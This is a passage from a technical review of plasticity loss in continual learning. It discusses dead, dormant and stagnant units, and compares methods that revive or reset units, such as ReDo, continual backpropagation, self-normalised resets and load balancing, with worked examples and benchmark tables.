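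Lyle and colleagues (2024) conclude that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so preventing one does not rule out the others. This would explain why the number of dead units can predict plasticity loss well in one network and be useless in another.

### Other causes that need no dead units

**Units that turn linear.** A shift in a unit's input sums can leave it always on, and so nearly linear, instead of dead. A count of dead units doesn't include these units, which Lyle and colleagues call "zombie units". They found that the number of zombie units jumped right after a task change in convolutional networks with several activation functions.

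**Large targets.** The 2024 paper also describes networks that lost plasticity while training on a single, unchanging task. The networks learned to output a random number plus a constant for each MNIST image, and then had to learn new random numbers. The larger the constant, the worse they did on the second task. They had stored the constant along one direction of a layer's activity, which dominated the other directions. Reinforcement learning agents face a similar problem as they improve, because the rewards they expect grow.

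Growing weights can slow learning in a network with normalisation layers, even if every unit is active. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes this as a falling effective learning rate. Multiplying the weights that feed into such a layer by 10 does not change the output, but it makes their gradient a tenth as large. A step of plain SGD is then a tenth as long and the weights are ten times as long, so the step changes their direction only a hundredth as much. Adam's steps do not depend on the gradient's size, so they change the direction a tenth as much.

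**Loss of rank or curvature directions.** If the outputs of a thousand live units are all multiples of one another, the layer has an effective rank of 1 and gives the next layer no more information than one unit would. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) proposes a related explanation, that the loss surface of a new task comes to curve in fewer directions, which leaves fewer useful ways to change the weights. The paper also notes that rank only sometimes falls along with plasticity, and that growing weights do not necessarily cause plasticity to fall.

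**Lopsided weight matrices.** The error signal travels back to the lower layers through the same weights that carry activity forward, and a weight matrix can amplify some directions and shrink others. If it multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.01, only 1% of a new task's error signal in the second direction reaches the layers below. Kastner and colleagues found that this imbalance grew roughly exponentially during training on random labels, in every layer except the last. To test its effect separately, they started networks with different numbers of strong directions but the same overall weight size. Networks with fewer strong directions took longer to fit a set of digits perfectly.

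**Outdated optimiser statistics.** Adam takes oversized steps after a unit's long silence, but it can also take them when a task change suddenly increases the gradients, even if the unit was never silent. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.01, so each step is about one learning rate, and a task change raises the gradient to 1. With the usual decay rates, the next step is about 3.3 learning rates, and after a dozen steps the step size reaches about 6.6. These large steps can also kill units, so outdated statistics may cause both plasticity loss and dead units. When the 2023 paper's networks had to memorise new random labels for MNIST images, default Adam became unstable and silenced most of their ReLU units. Decaying the second average faster and using a larger constant in the denominator fixed this.

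### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight transformer language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each cycle covered all eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell. They reset the optimiser at every change of language, so outdated optimiser statistics can't explain their results.

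Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but larger ones did so later. The 5M and 12M models got worse right after the first cycle, and the 83M model only after the seventh. The time before the decline began grew in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delayed it by about 77%. Three of the models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline does not require abrupt changes between languages.

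The researchers counted dormant units in the layers between the attention layers, using a threshold of 1% of the layer's average output. Over 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53M model were dormant, and nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106M model. The share rose with training in both models. But in the 12M model, which lost the most plasticity, the share stopped rising at the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse.

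The size of the weights predicted the decline no better. The 106M model began to decline after the eighth cycle, but its average weight shrank from then until the twentieth. The 53M model learned Vietnamese faster and faster up to the seventh cycle while its weights were growing. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out relevant earlier words, came to spread their attention almost evenly or to focus it on very few words, but this did not track the decline consistently either.

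A layer measured as 95% dormant may have a smaller share of dead units. The models use GeLU, which lets a small gradient through for most negative sums. Dormancy is also measured relative to the layer's average output, so a few very active units can make all the others look dormant. In a layer of 100 units, if four have an average output of 100 and the rest 0.04, the layer's average is about 4.04 and the 96 weaker units score just under 0.01, which counts as dormant. If the four strong units dropped to 0.04, none of the 100 would count as dormant, even though the other 96 had not changed. The counts also come from Vietnamese text, so some of the dormant units may have been resting units that respond to other languages.

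Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe their measurements as correlational. They did not, for example, revive the dormant units in the eighth layer of the 53M model and check whether the model then learned Vietnamese faster. Their counts show that nearly a whole layer of a language model can become dormant, but not that this slows the model's later training.

### Measuring gradients instead of outputs

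Dormancy measures how much a unit contributes to the output, while plasticity depends on how much the unit can still change. A dead ReLU unit neither contributes nor changes, because its output and gradient are both zero, but a unit that contributes only weakly may still be able to change a lot.

In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the shares of dormant units and of units with a negligible gradient in a simulation where several drones provide emergency phone coverage and share one control network. In one layer, about 45% of the units were dormant, but only about 17% had a negligible gradient, so at least 62% of the dormant units were still learning. In another layer, both shares were about 62%, as expected if the dormant units were truly dead. Which units counted as dormant also depended on which drone's observations went into the network. In the layers that chose actions,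 dormancy differed between drones for 5–18% of the units.

The gap depends heavily on the thresholds, though. Qiu and colleagues called a unit dormant if its output was below half the layer's average, but gradient-silent only if its gradient was below 8% of the average. A stricter threshold for dormancy would have narrowed the gap. The network also had only 32 units per layer, so each unit accounted for about 3 percentage points.

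Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, divide the length of each unit's gradient by the length of its weights. Suppose two units have gradients of length 0.01, but one has weights of length 1 and the other has weights of length 10. The ratios are 0.01 and 0.001, which average 0.0055. Dividing each ratio by this average gives scores of 1.8 and 0.18. Units that score below 0.25 count as stagnant, so the second unit is stagnant even if it is active for every input.

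In teams of agents that learned a series of simple games and then returned to the first, stagnant units, which are active but have small gradients, were associated with slower learning. The researchers report that these units track plasticity loss more closely than dormant units do. They also deliberately shrank the gradients of some units without changing the units' outputs, and the agents' errors grew with the number of units affected. This shows that blocking learning in active units can do harm, which is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that the stagnant units that arise in ordinary training cause plasticity loss.

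Because each score is divided by the layer's average, the measure also can't detect a slowdown that affects every unit equally. If all the weights in a layer grew tenfold while the gradients stayed the same, every unit would learn more slowly relative to its size, but the scores and the number of units counted as stagnant would not change.

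## Keeping units alive and bringing them back

The simplest way to avoid dead units in a top-k layer is to delay the competition between units until each has learned something. Other methods even out the competition, restart units that have stopped contributing, or adjust each unit's threshold during training.

### Letting every unit learn first

Bricken and colleagues start with k equal to the size of the layer and lower it steadily, which they call annealing. In epoch $E$,

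$$k = \max\Big(k_{\text{target}},\ \Big\lfloor k_{\max} - \frac{E\,(k_{\max}-k_{\text{target}})}{s}\Big\rfloor\Big),$$

where $s$ is the number of epochs the decline takes and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If k goes from 1,000 to 10 over 100 epochs, it is 505 at epoch 50, 109 at epoch 90 and 10 from epoch 100 on.

Raising k can't activate a unit with a negative input sum, because ReLU sets its output to zero. Annealing works in this network because its weights and inputs can't be negative and it has no biases, so every sum is positive. When Bricken and colleagues allowed negative weights and trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, annealing left units dead.

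For that case they use a rule modelled on GABA, a chemical messenger that inhibits mature neurons in the brain but excites young ones. A young neuron pumps chloride in, and GABA lets it flow back out, which raises the cell's voltage. Later the neuron pumps chloride out instead, and GABA lowers the voltage. Gozel and Gerstner (2021), in *A functional model of adult dentate gyrus neurogenesis*, used this switch to model how newborn neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, come to represent new features. Their model depends on when the switch happens, and they treat the switch as instantaneous. Experiments suggest that it takes less than a day.

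The artificial "GABA switch" is gradual. Let $I$ be the (k+1)-th largest positive input sum in the layer, with k at its final value, and let $C_i$ count how often unit $i$ has been active since training began. The unit's output is then

$$h_i = \max(0,\ z_i - \lambda_i I), \qquad \lambda_i = \min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(-1,\ -1 + \frac{2C_i}{s}\Big)\Big),$$

where $s$ is now a number of activations. Take the layer from the first section, with input sums 2.1, −0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.3 and k = 2, so that $I$ is 0.9. If all five units have the same λ, the outputs are as follows.

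| λ | Stage | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | start of training | 3.0, 0.5, 1.8, 2.5, 1.2 |
| 0 | halfway | 2.1, 0, 0.9, 1.6, 0.3 |
| 1 | end of the switch | 1.2, 0, 0, 0.7, 0 |

At the start, even the unit with the negative sum is active and can learn. But a unit with a sum of −1.2 would stay inactive, because the excitation is only 0.9. Each unit has its own count, so a rarely active unit switches later than one that is often active.

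With $s$ = 250,000, a unit that responds to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 reaches the halfway point after 2.5 epochs and the end after 5. That was long enough for a layer trained on frozen image features. Annealing also left no dead units in that layer, even with negative weights. On raw pixels, Bricken and colleagues set $s$ to 5,000,000, or 100 epochs for such a unit, without searching for the lowest value that works. When all weights were non-negative, annealing and the switch gave the same number of dead units and the same accuracy, so the simpler rule is enough in that case.

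Both methods fail if the learning rate is so low that the units have not reached the data when the competition starts, as happened with plain SGD on CIFAR-10 pixels. A higher learning rate or a larger $s$ fixes this, and the only drawback of a larger $s$ is longer training. Bricken and colleagues also recommend pre-training using SGD with momentum because it is less sensitive to the learning rate, although networks trained with it forgot more than those trained with plain SGD when they learned tasks in sequence.

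Annealing doesn't erase old knowledge, because it happens before the first task. Repeating it later isn't safe, because raising k again would let a new task train every unit, including the ones that store old tasks. So a unit that dies partway through the sequence needs another remedy.

### Subtraction against masking

Once k has reached its final value, subtracting the (k+1)-th largest sum from the k largest sums protects old tasks better than masking, which passes the k largest on unchanged.

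Suppose k is 2 and the three strongest sums are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. Masking passes on 0.95 and 0.94, while subtracting the third sum leaves 0.02 and 0.01. If the third sum were 0.50, subtraction would leave 0.45 and 0.44. The gradient of an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, so for the same error, subtraction changes the strongest unit's outgoing weights about a fiftieth as much as masking does when the third sum is 0.93, and about half as much when it is 0.50. When a unit slips from second to third place, its output fades to zero under subtraction but drops abruptly from about 0.94 under masking.

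It is less clear why this should leave fewer units silent during each task. Bricken and colleagues suggest that random batches sometimes pull units towards a new task even though other units are closer to it. Large updates would then move too many units onto the new task, and small updates would move fewer. But subtraction kept its advantage when they raised the batch size from 128 to 10,000, which makes updates much less random. They therefore think it matters more that the update size adapts to how crowded the region is.

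Some of subtraction's gain in memory comes at the expense of learning. Subtraction gave much lower accuracy than masking in pre-training, and it also had lower training and validation accuracy within each pair of classes. Bricken and colleagues did not work out why subtraction does worse on a single task.

### Evening out the competition

In the same network, the training algorithm ends every step by setting negative incoming weights to zero and rescaling each unit's incoming weights to length 1. These steps, together with the absence of biases, prevent greedy units, which win almost regardless of the input. They don't help a unit whose weights point away from the data, so the network also needs annealing.

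Boosting goes further and gives units a handicap according to how often they have won. Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman used it in a top-k network in 2019. As Bricken and colleagues describe it, a unit ranks higher in the competition the less active it has been. One rule with this effect multiplies each input sum by

$$b_i = e^{\beta\,(k/n - \rho_i)}$$

before choosing the top k, where $\rho_i$ is the unit's recent firing rate and $k/n$ the rate it would have in an evenly used layer. With $k/n$ at 1% and $\beta = 1$, a unit that is active for half of the inputs gets a factor of 0.61 and a dead unit 1.01. If their sums are 1.0 and 0.8, the boosted values are 0.61 and 0.81, so the dead unit wins and gets its first gradient. A multiplier cannot turn a negative sum positive, so this version would not revive a unit that is dead at the threshold.

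Bricken and colleagues decided against boosting because they found it biologically implausible. A more practical drawback, when a network learns a sequence of tasks, is that boosting would also affect resting units, which are as inactive as dead ones. A resting unit's boost would grow until it won some of the new task's inputs, and training on the new task would then overwrite what the unit had learned.

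Vector-quantised and mixture-of-experts models instead add a loss term that rewards using neglected codebook entries or experts. Another method is to initialise units from the data, for example by setting their weights to the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the data changes over time, units initialised on the first task's data may suit later tasks poorly.

### Restarting units in sparse autoencoders

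Sparse autoencoders have their own revival methods, which Simon and colleagues describe briefly. All of them make use of the error that the live units leave. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the live units reproduce it as (3, 1), so that the error is (0, 3). AuxK has the dead units attempt a second reconstruction, this time of the error. If $\hat{x}$ is the live units' output and $\hat{e}$ the dead units' output, the loss becomes

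$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert (x-\hat{x})-\hat{e}\rVert^2,$$

with a small weight α on the extra term. If the dead units produce (0, 1), the extra term is 4α, and its gradient pushes them to produce more along the second coordinate. Ghost gradients similarly send a training signal through a reconstruction computed from dead units. As the second section explained, these signals hardly reach units whose input sums are far below zero.

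Resampling can change a dead unit's weights without a gradient. At intervals, it replaces them with new ones that point towards directions the autoencoder reproduces badly, which is (0, 1) in the example. Because the old weights are gone, it doesn't matter how negative the old sums were.

A method first has to identify which units are dead. The usual test is a period without activation, whose length varies widely between studies. Wrongly resetting a unit does fairly little harm in an autoencoder, which normally trains on one shuffled dataset and can use the remaining data to relearn what was lost.

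### Resetting units while tasks change

Several methods for continual learning reset units in the same way and differ mainly in how they pick them. They give each chosen unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so it adds nothing to the network's output at first. The outgoing weights can still learn, because their gradient depends on the unit's output, which is no longer zero for every input. Once they have moved away from zero, the incoming weights get a gradient too.

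**ReDo** (recycling dormant neurons), a method by Sokar and colleagues, computes every unit's dormancy score at regular intervals and resets the units at or below a threshold τ. In the five-unit layer from the first section, τ = 0.1 selects units D and E. Resetting E changes no output on that data, while resetting D removes a contribution of 0.04 times its outgoing weights. In their tests, random outgoing weights did as well or worse, and scaling incoming weights to the average length in live units made little difference.

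ReDo was tested on 17 Atari games with DQN agents, which normally make one training update for every four steps of play. More updates per step should let an agent learn more from the same experience, but they also left more units dormant. Without ReDo, scores collapsed as the rate rose to two updates per step, while agents using ReDo improved. At one update per step, ReDo also did better than weight decay and than resetting entire parts of the network.

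The dormant units in these agents seem to have been expendable. Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant, and when Sokar and colleagues deleted every unit as soon as it became dormant, the scores did not drop. However, each agent played only one game, so no unit could have been storing what the agent had learned from another.

**Continual backpropagation.** Dohare and colleagues reset a tiny share of the least useful units at every step, whether or not any of them are dead. Their measure of usefulness is a running average, which Purice (2025), in *Maintaining Plasticity for Deep Continual Learning*, restates as

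$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_m |v_{mi}|,$$

where $v_{mi}$ are the unit's outgoing weights and η is a decay rate such as 0.99. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights whose sizes add up to 20 has a utility of 2. One with an output of 1 and weights that add up to 0.5 has a utility of 0.5, so the method would reset the more active unit first.

A replacement rate sets how many units the method resets. In a layer of 1,000 units, a rate of 0.00001 amounts to a hundredth of a unit per step, so the method resets one unit every 100 steps. New units are exempt until they reach a certain age, because their outgoing weights start at zero and the method would otherwise reset them first.

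In the class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, ordinary training ended 5% below a network retrained from scratch on all 100 classes, and continual backpropagation closed the gap. Continual backpropagation also largely preserved the simulated ant-like robot's performance when the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. In that test, Dohare and colleagues added a slight L2 penalty on the weights, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings.

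**Self-normalised resets.** Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compare each unit with its own past instead of with its neighbours. The method counts the inputs since the unit was last active and resets the unit if so long a gap would be very unlikely at its usual firing rate. If a unit is active for a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently each time, a gap of at least $a$ inputs has the probability

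$$P(A\ge a) = (1-p)^{a-1}.$$

With a cut-off of 0.001, the method resets a unit after 11 inputs in a row without activity if the unit is normally active half the time, and after 689 if it is normally active 1% of the time. No fixed waiting time suits both. At 350 inputs, halfway between the two, the busy unit would stay dead for far longer than necessary, and the rarely active one would have a 3% chance of being wrongly reset in each gap between activations, instead of 0.1%. Farias and Jozefiak prove that a cut-off of this kind is optimal if the penalty for late detection grows with a unit's firing rate. Their proof compares it with a simplified method that waits a fixed time for complete silence, which differs slightly from both ReDo and continual backpropagation.

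By the same formula, the test gives more false alarms for busier units, because they go through their gaps faster. At a firing rate of 50%, a false alarm would occur about once in 2,000 inputs, so the cut-off has to be very small when tasks are long.

The table gives the average accuracy on the last tenth of the tasks, with SGD as the optimiser. In the two tests with random labels, the network had to memorise new labels for the same images in each task.

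| Method | Shuffled digits | Digits, random labels | Photos, random labels | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71% | 11% | 18% | 78% |
| Self-normalised resets | 85% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Continual backpropagation | 84% | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| ReDo | 83% | 72% | 98% | 87% |
| Penalty towards the starting weights | 83% | 91% | 97% | 83% |

With Adam, self-normalised resets stayed at 85% or above, while continual backpropagation fell to 33% on the photos with random labels and ReDo to 74%. Most of these scores measure how well the network fits its training data, but Farias and Jozefiak found similar rankings in a smaller set of tests on held-out images.

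Resets helped transformers much less. A small transformer learned 500 versions of a passage from *The Tempest*, each with the vocabulary shuffled. On the last 50 versions, its average loss was 3.01 with plain training, 3.02 with self-normalised resets, and 0.31 with an L2 penalty. Resets apply only to the units between the attention layers, and the attention weights had kept growing. An L2 penalty on only the attention weights gave a loss of 0.11, and adding resets reduced it to 0.09, the lowest result.

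Resets may matter more in larger transformers. In a version with 16 times as many weights, trained on more text, 33% of the units were inactive at any given step under the L2 penalty, compared with 0.06% in the small one. Adding resets left almost none of them inactive and lowered the loss on the last tasks from 0.41 to 0.33. That comparison is based on four runs, and their results varied by almost as much as the difference.

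Farias and Jozefiak also prove a result about a single ReLU unit that helps explain why an L2 penalty alone may not be enough. If a new task requires weights that point in the opposite direction to the current ones, gradient descent, with or without the penalty, does no better on average than a unit that always outputs zero. If the unit instead gets new random weights whenever its average output falls too low, its average error shrinks towards zero. The new task in this proof is deliberately chosen as a worst case for the current weights.

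### Moving the threshold instead of the weights

Robine and colleagues object that resets destroy what a unit has learned and act only after it has stopped being useful. Their alternative, load balancing, adds an offset $\beta_i$ to each unit's input sum and adjusts it after every batch to hold the firing rate within a range:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\beta_i+\alpha & \text{if } \bar\rho_i<\rho_{\min}\\ \beta_i-\alpha & \text{if } \bar\rho_i>\rho_{\max}\\ \beta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

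Here $\bar\rho_i$ is a running average of the firing rate that gives the newest batch a weight of 1%, and α is 0.001. Gradient descent treats the offset as a constant.

Suppose a dead unit's input sums are spread evenly between −0.5 and −0.1 and the target is 50%. The offset rises by 0.001 per batch, so after a little over 100 batches the largest sums cross zero and the unit gets its first gradient. If its weights stayed the same, it would be active for half the inputs after about 300 batches. Unlike AuxK, this method works however far below zero the sums are, given enough time. It works best with a normalisation layer just before the offset, because otherwise the biases of the layer below can counteract it.

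The table shows test accuracy near the end of 2,000 Continual ImageNet tasks and over the last stages of class-incremental CIFAR-100. All networks in the second column use batch normalisation and an L2 penalty. In the first column, load balancing also uses them, but the four methods listed above the row for batch normalisation and L2 do not.

| Method | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
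| Plain training | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| ReDo | 81.7% | 72.7% |
| Penalty towards the starting weights | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8% | 76.7% |
| Batch normalisation and L2 penalty | 88.8% | as plain training |
| Load balancing, 5–95% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Load balancing, 50% | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| New network at every stage | not tested | 76.6% |

On Continual ImageNet, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty add almost 10 points over plain training, and load balancing adds another 0.99. Continual backpropagation with the same two techniques reached 89.3%. These differences are small but reliable, because Robine and colleagues ran every method on the same ten task sequences. Compared run by run, the gain from load balancing has a standard error of 0.05.

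On CIFAR-100, the loosest range, which only rules out units that are nearly always off or nearly always on, gave about three quarters of the gain over plain training. Tightening the range to 50% gave the rest. This fits the idea that the extremes cause most of the harm, but it does not separate the effect of dead units from that of always-on ones.

On CIFAR-100, ReDo did worse than plain training, and its network ended with 62.3% dormant units, compared with 50.0% without it. These results are from the best setting that Robine and colleagues tried, which reset all units scoring 0.1 or less every 100 steps. They counted dormant units at a stricter threshold of 0.01, so most of those units had probably fallen silent again within 100 steps of a reset. Resetting a unit's weights doesn't remove whatever made it fall silent. On Continual ImageNet, ReDo removed most of the silent units, but many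 others then fired for 75–95% of inputs, which makes them nearly linear.

The two comparisons disagree about whether ReDo or continual backpropagation is the better reset method on Continual ImageNet. Farias and Jozefiak found ReDo 3 points ahead, and Robine and colleagues found it 7 points behind. The earlier test had 500 tasks with 10 passes through the data for each, and the later one had 2,000 tasks with 250 passes, so ReDo may do worse in long training.

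Robine and colleagues also added load balancing to Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, and tested it on six Atari games. The agent with load balancing had the highest average score in four games and tied for the highest in the other two. Its margins over the same agent with layer normalisation alone were often within the variation between the five runs. In Phoenix, for example, it scored 7.4 times the human level, compared with 6.3 for layer normalisation alone, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.6. The agents did better when the part of the network that estimates the value of a situation had no load balancing.

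A firing rate of 50% is not always the best target, although the entropy argument favours it. The highest accuracy on Continual ImageNet, 91.2%, came from a network that combined an L2 penalty with layer normalisation without the usual learned scale and shift. Its firing rates were spread across the whole range from 0 to 100%, and forcing them all to 50% lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. All the target ranges in these tests were far from the 1% typical of a top-k layer.

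### What a reset can erase

Reset methods use recent data to identify dead units, and on that data a resting unit looks dead. Suppose a unit was active for half of task A's inputs and is silent for all of task B's. ReDo would reset it at the next check after B's data has replaced A's. In the settings that Robine and colleagues used, that check comes within 10 to 100 training steps.

Under continual backpropagation with a decay rate of 0.99, the unit's utility falls to 1% of its former value after about 460 steps of task B. Each Continual ImageNet task in Robine and colleagues' tests lasts about 3,000 steps. At their replacement rate of 0.0003, the method makes almost nine resets per task for every ten units in a layer, which probably leaves few resting units intact.

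Self-normalised resets would be the quickest, and they reset the units that task A used most before the others. With a cut-off of 0.001, they would reset this unit after 11 of B's inputs, but would reset a unit that responded to only 1% of A's inputs after 689.

The unit was silent on B's data, so setting its outgoing weights to zero leaves B's outputs and loss unchanged, but it removes the unit's whole contribution on A's data. Finer measures of usefulness have the same problem. Robine and colleagues mention a method by Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood that scores each weight by how much the loss changes when the weight is set to zero. If a weight serves only an old task, setting it to zero does not change the loss on current data.

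Load balancing does not directly erase anything, but it does change resting units. A resting unit never fires on B's data, so load balancing raises its offset until it responds to B, and B then trains it. In 3,000 steps the offset can move by up to 3, about three times the typical spread of input sums after normalisation. A shift that large would also change how the unit responds to A.

The benchmarks that favour these methods could not have shown such losses. Continual ImageNet and the main tests by Farias and Jozefiak measure performance only on the current task. In the class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, the old classes stay in the training data, so a unit that serves only those classes stays active, and a reset rule is unlikely to pick it.

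Bricken and colleagues measured both learning and retention and found that subtraction improved retention but slowed learning. They did not test resets. The closest evidence on the harm from removing units comes from Jin and Li's experiment, in which networks that deleted little-used units did worse on a rare kind of image than networks that set them aside. A direct test would apply each reset method to a class-incremental sequence without the old data and report accuracy on each new task and on the old ones.

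A reset rule could avoid resetting resting units if it also checked them on a few stored examples from old tasks, or if it recorded how much each task had used them. For instance, continual backpropagation could keep the highest utility a unit reached in any task instead of letting that value decay. But a layer of fixed size would then gradually run out of units for new tasks, as it does when a method freezes old units.
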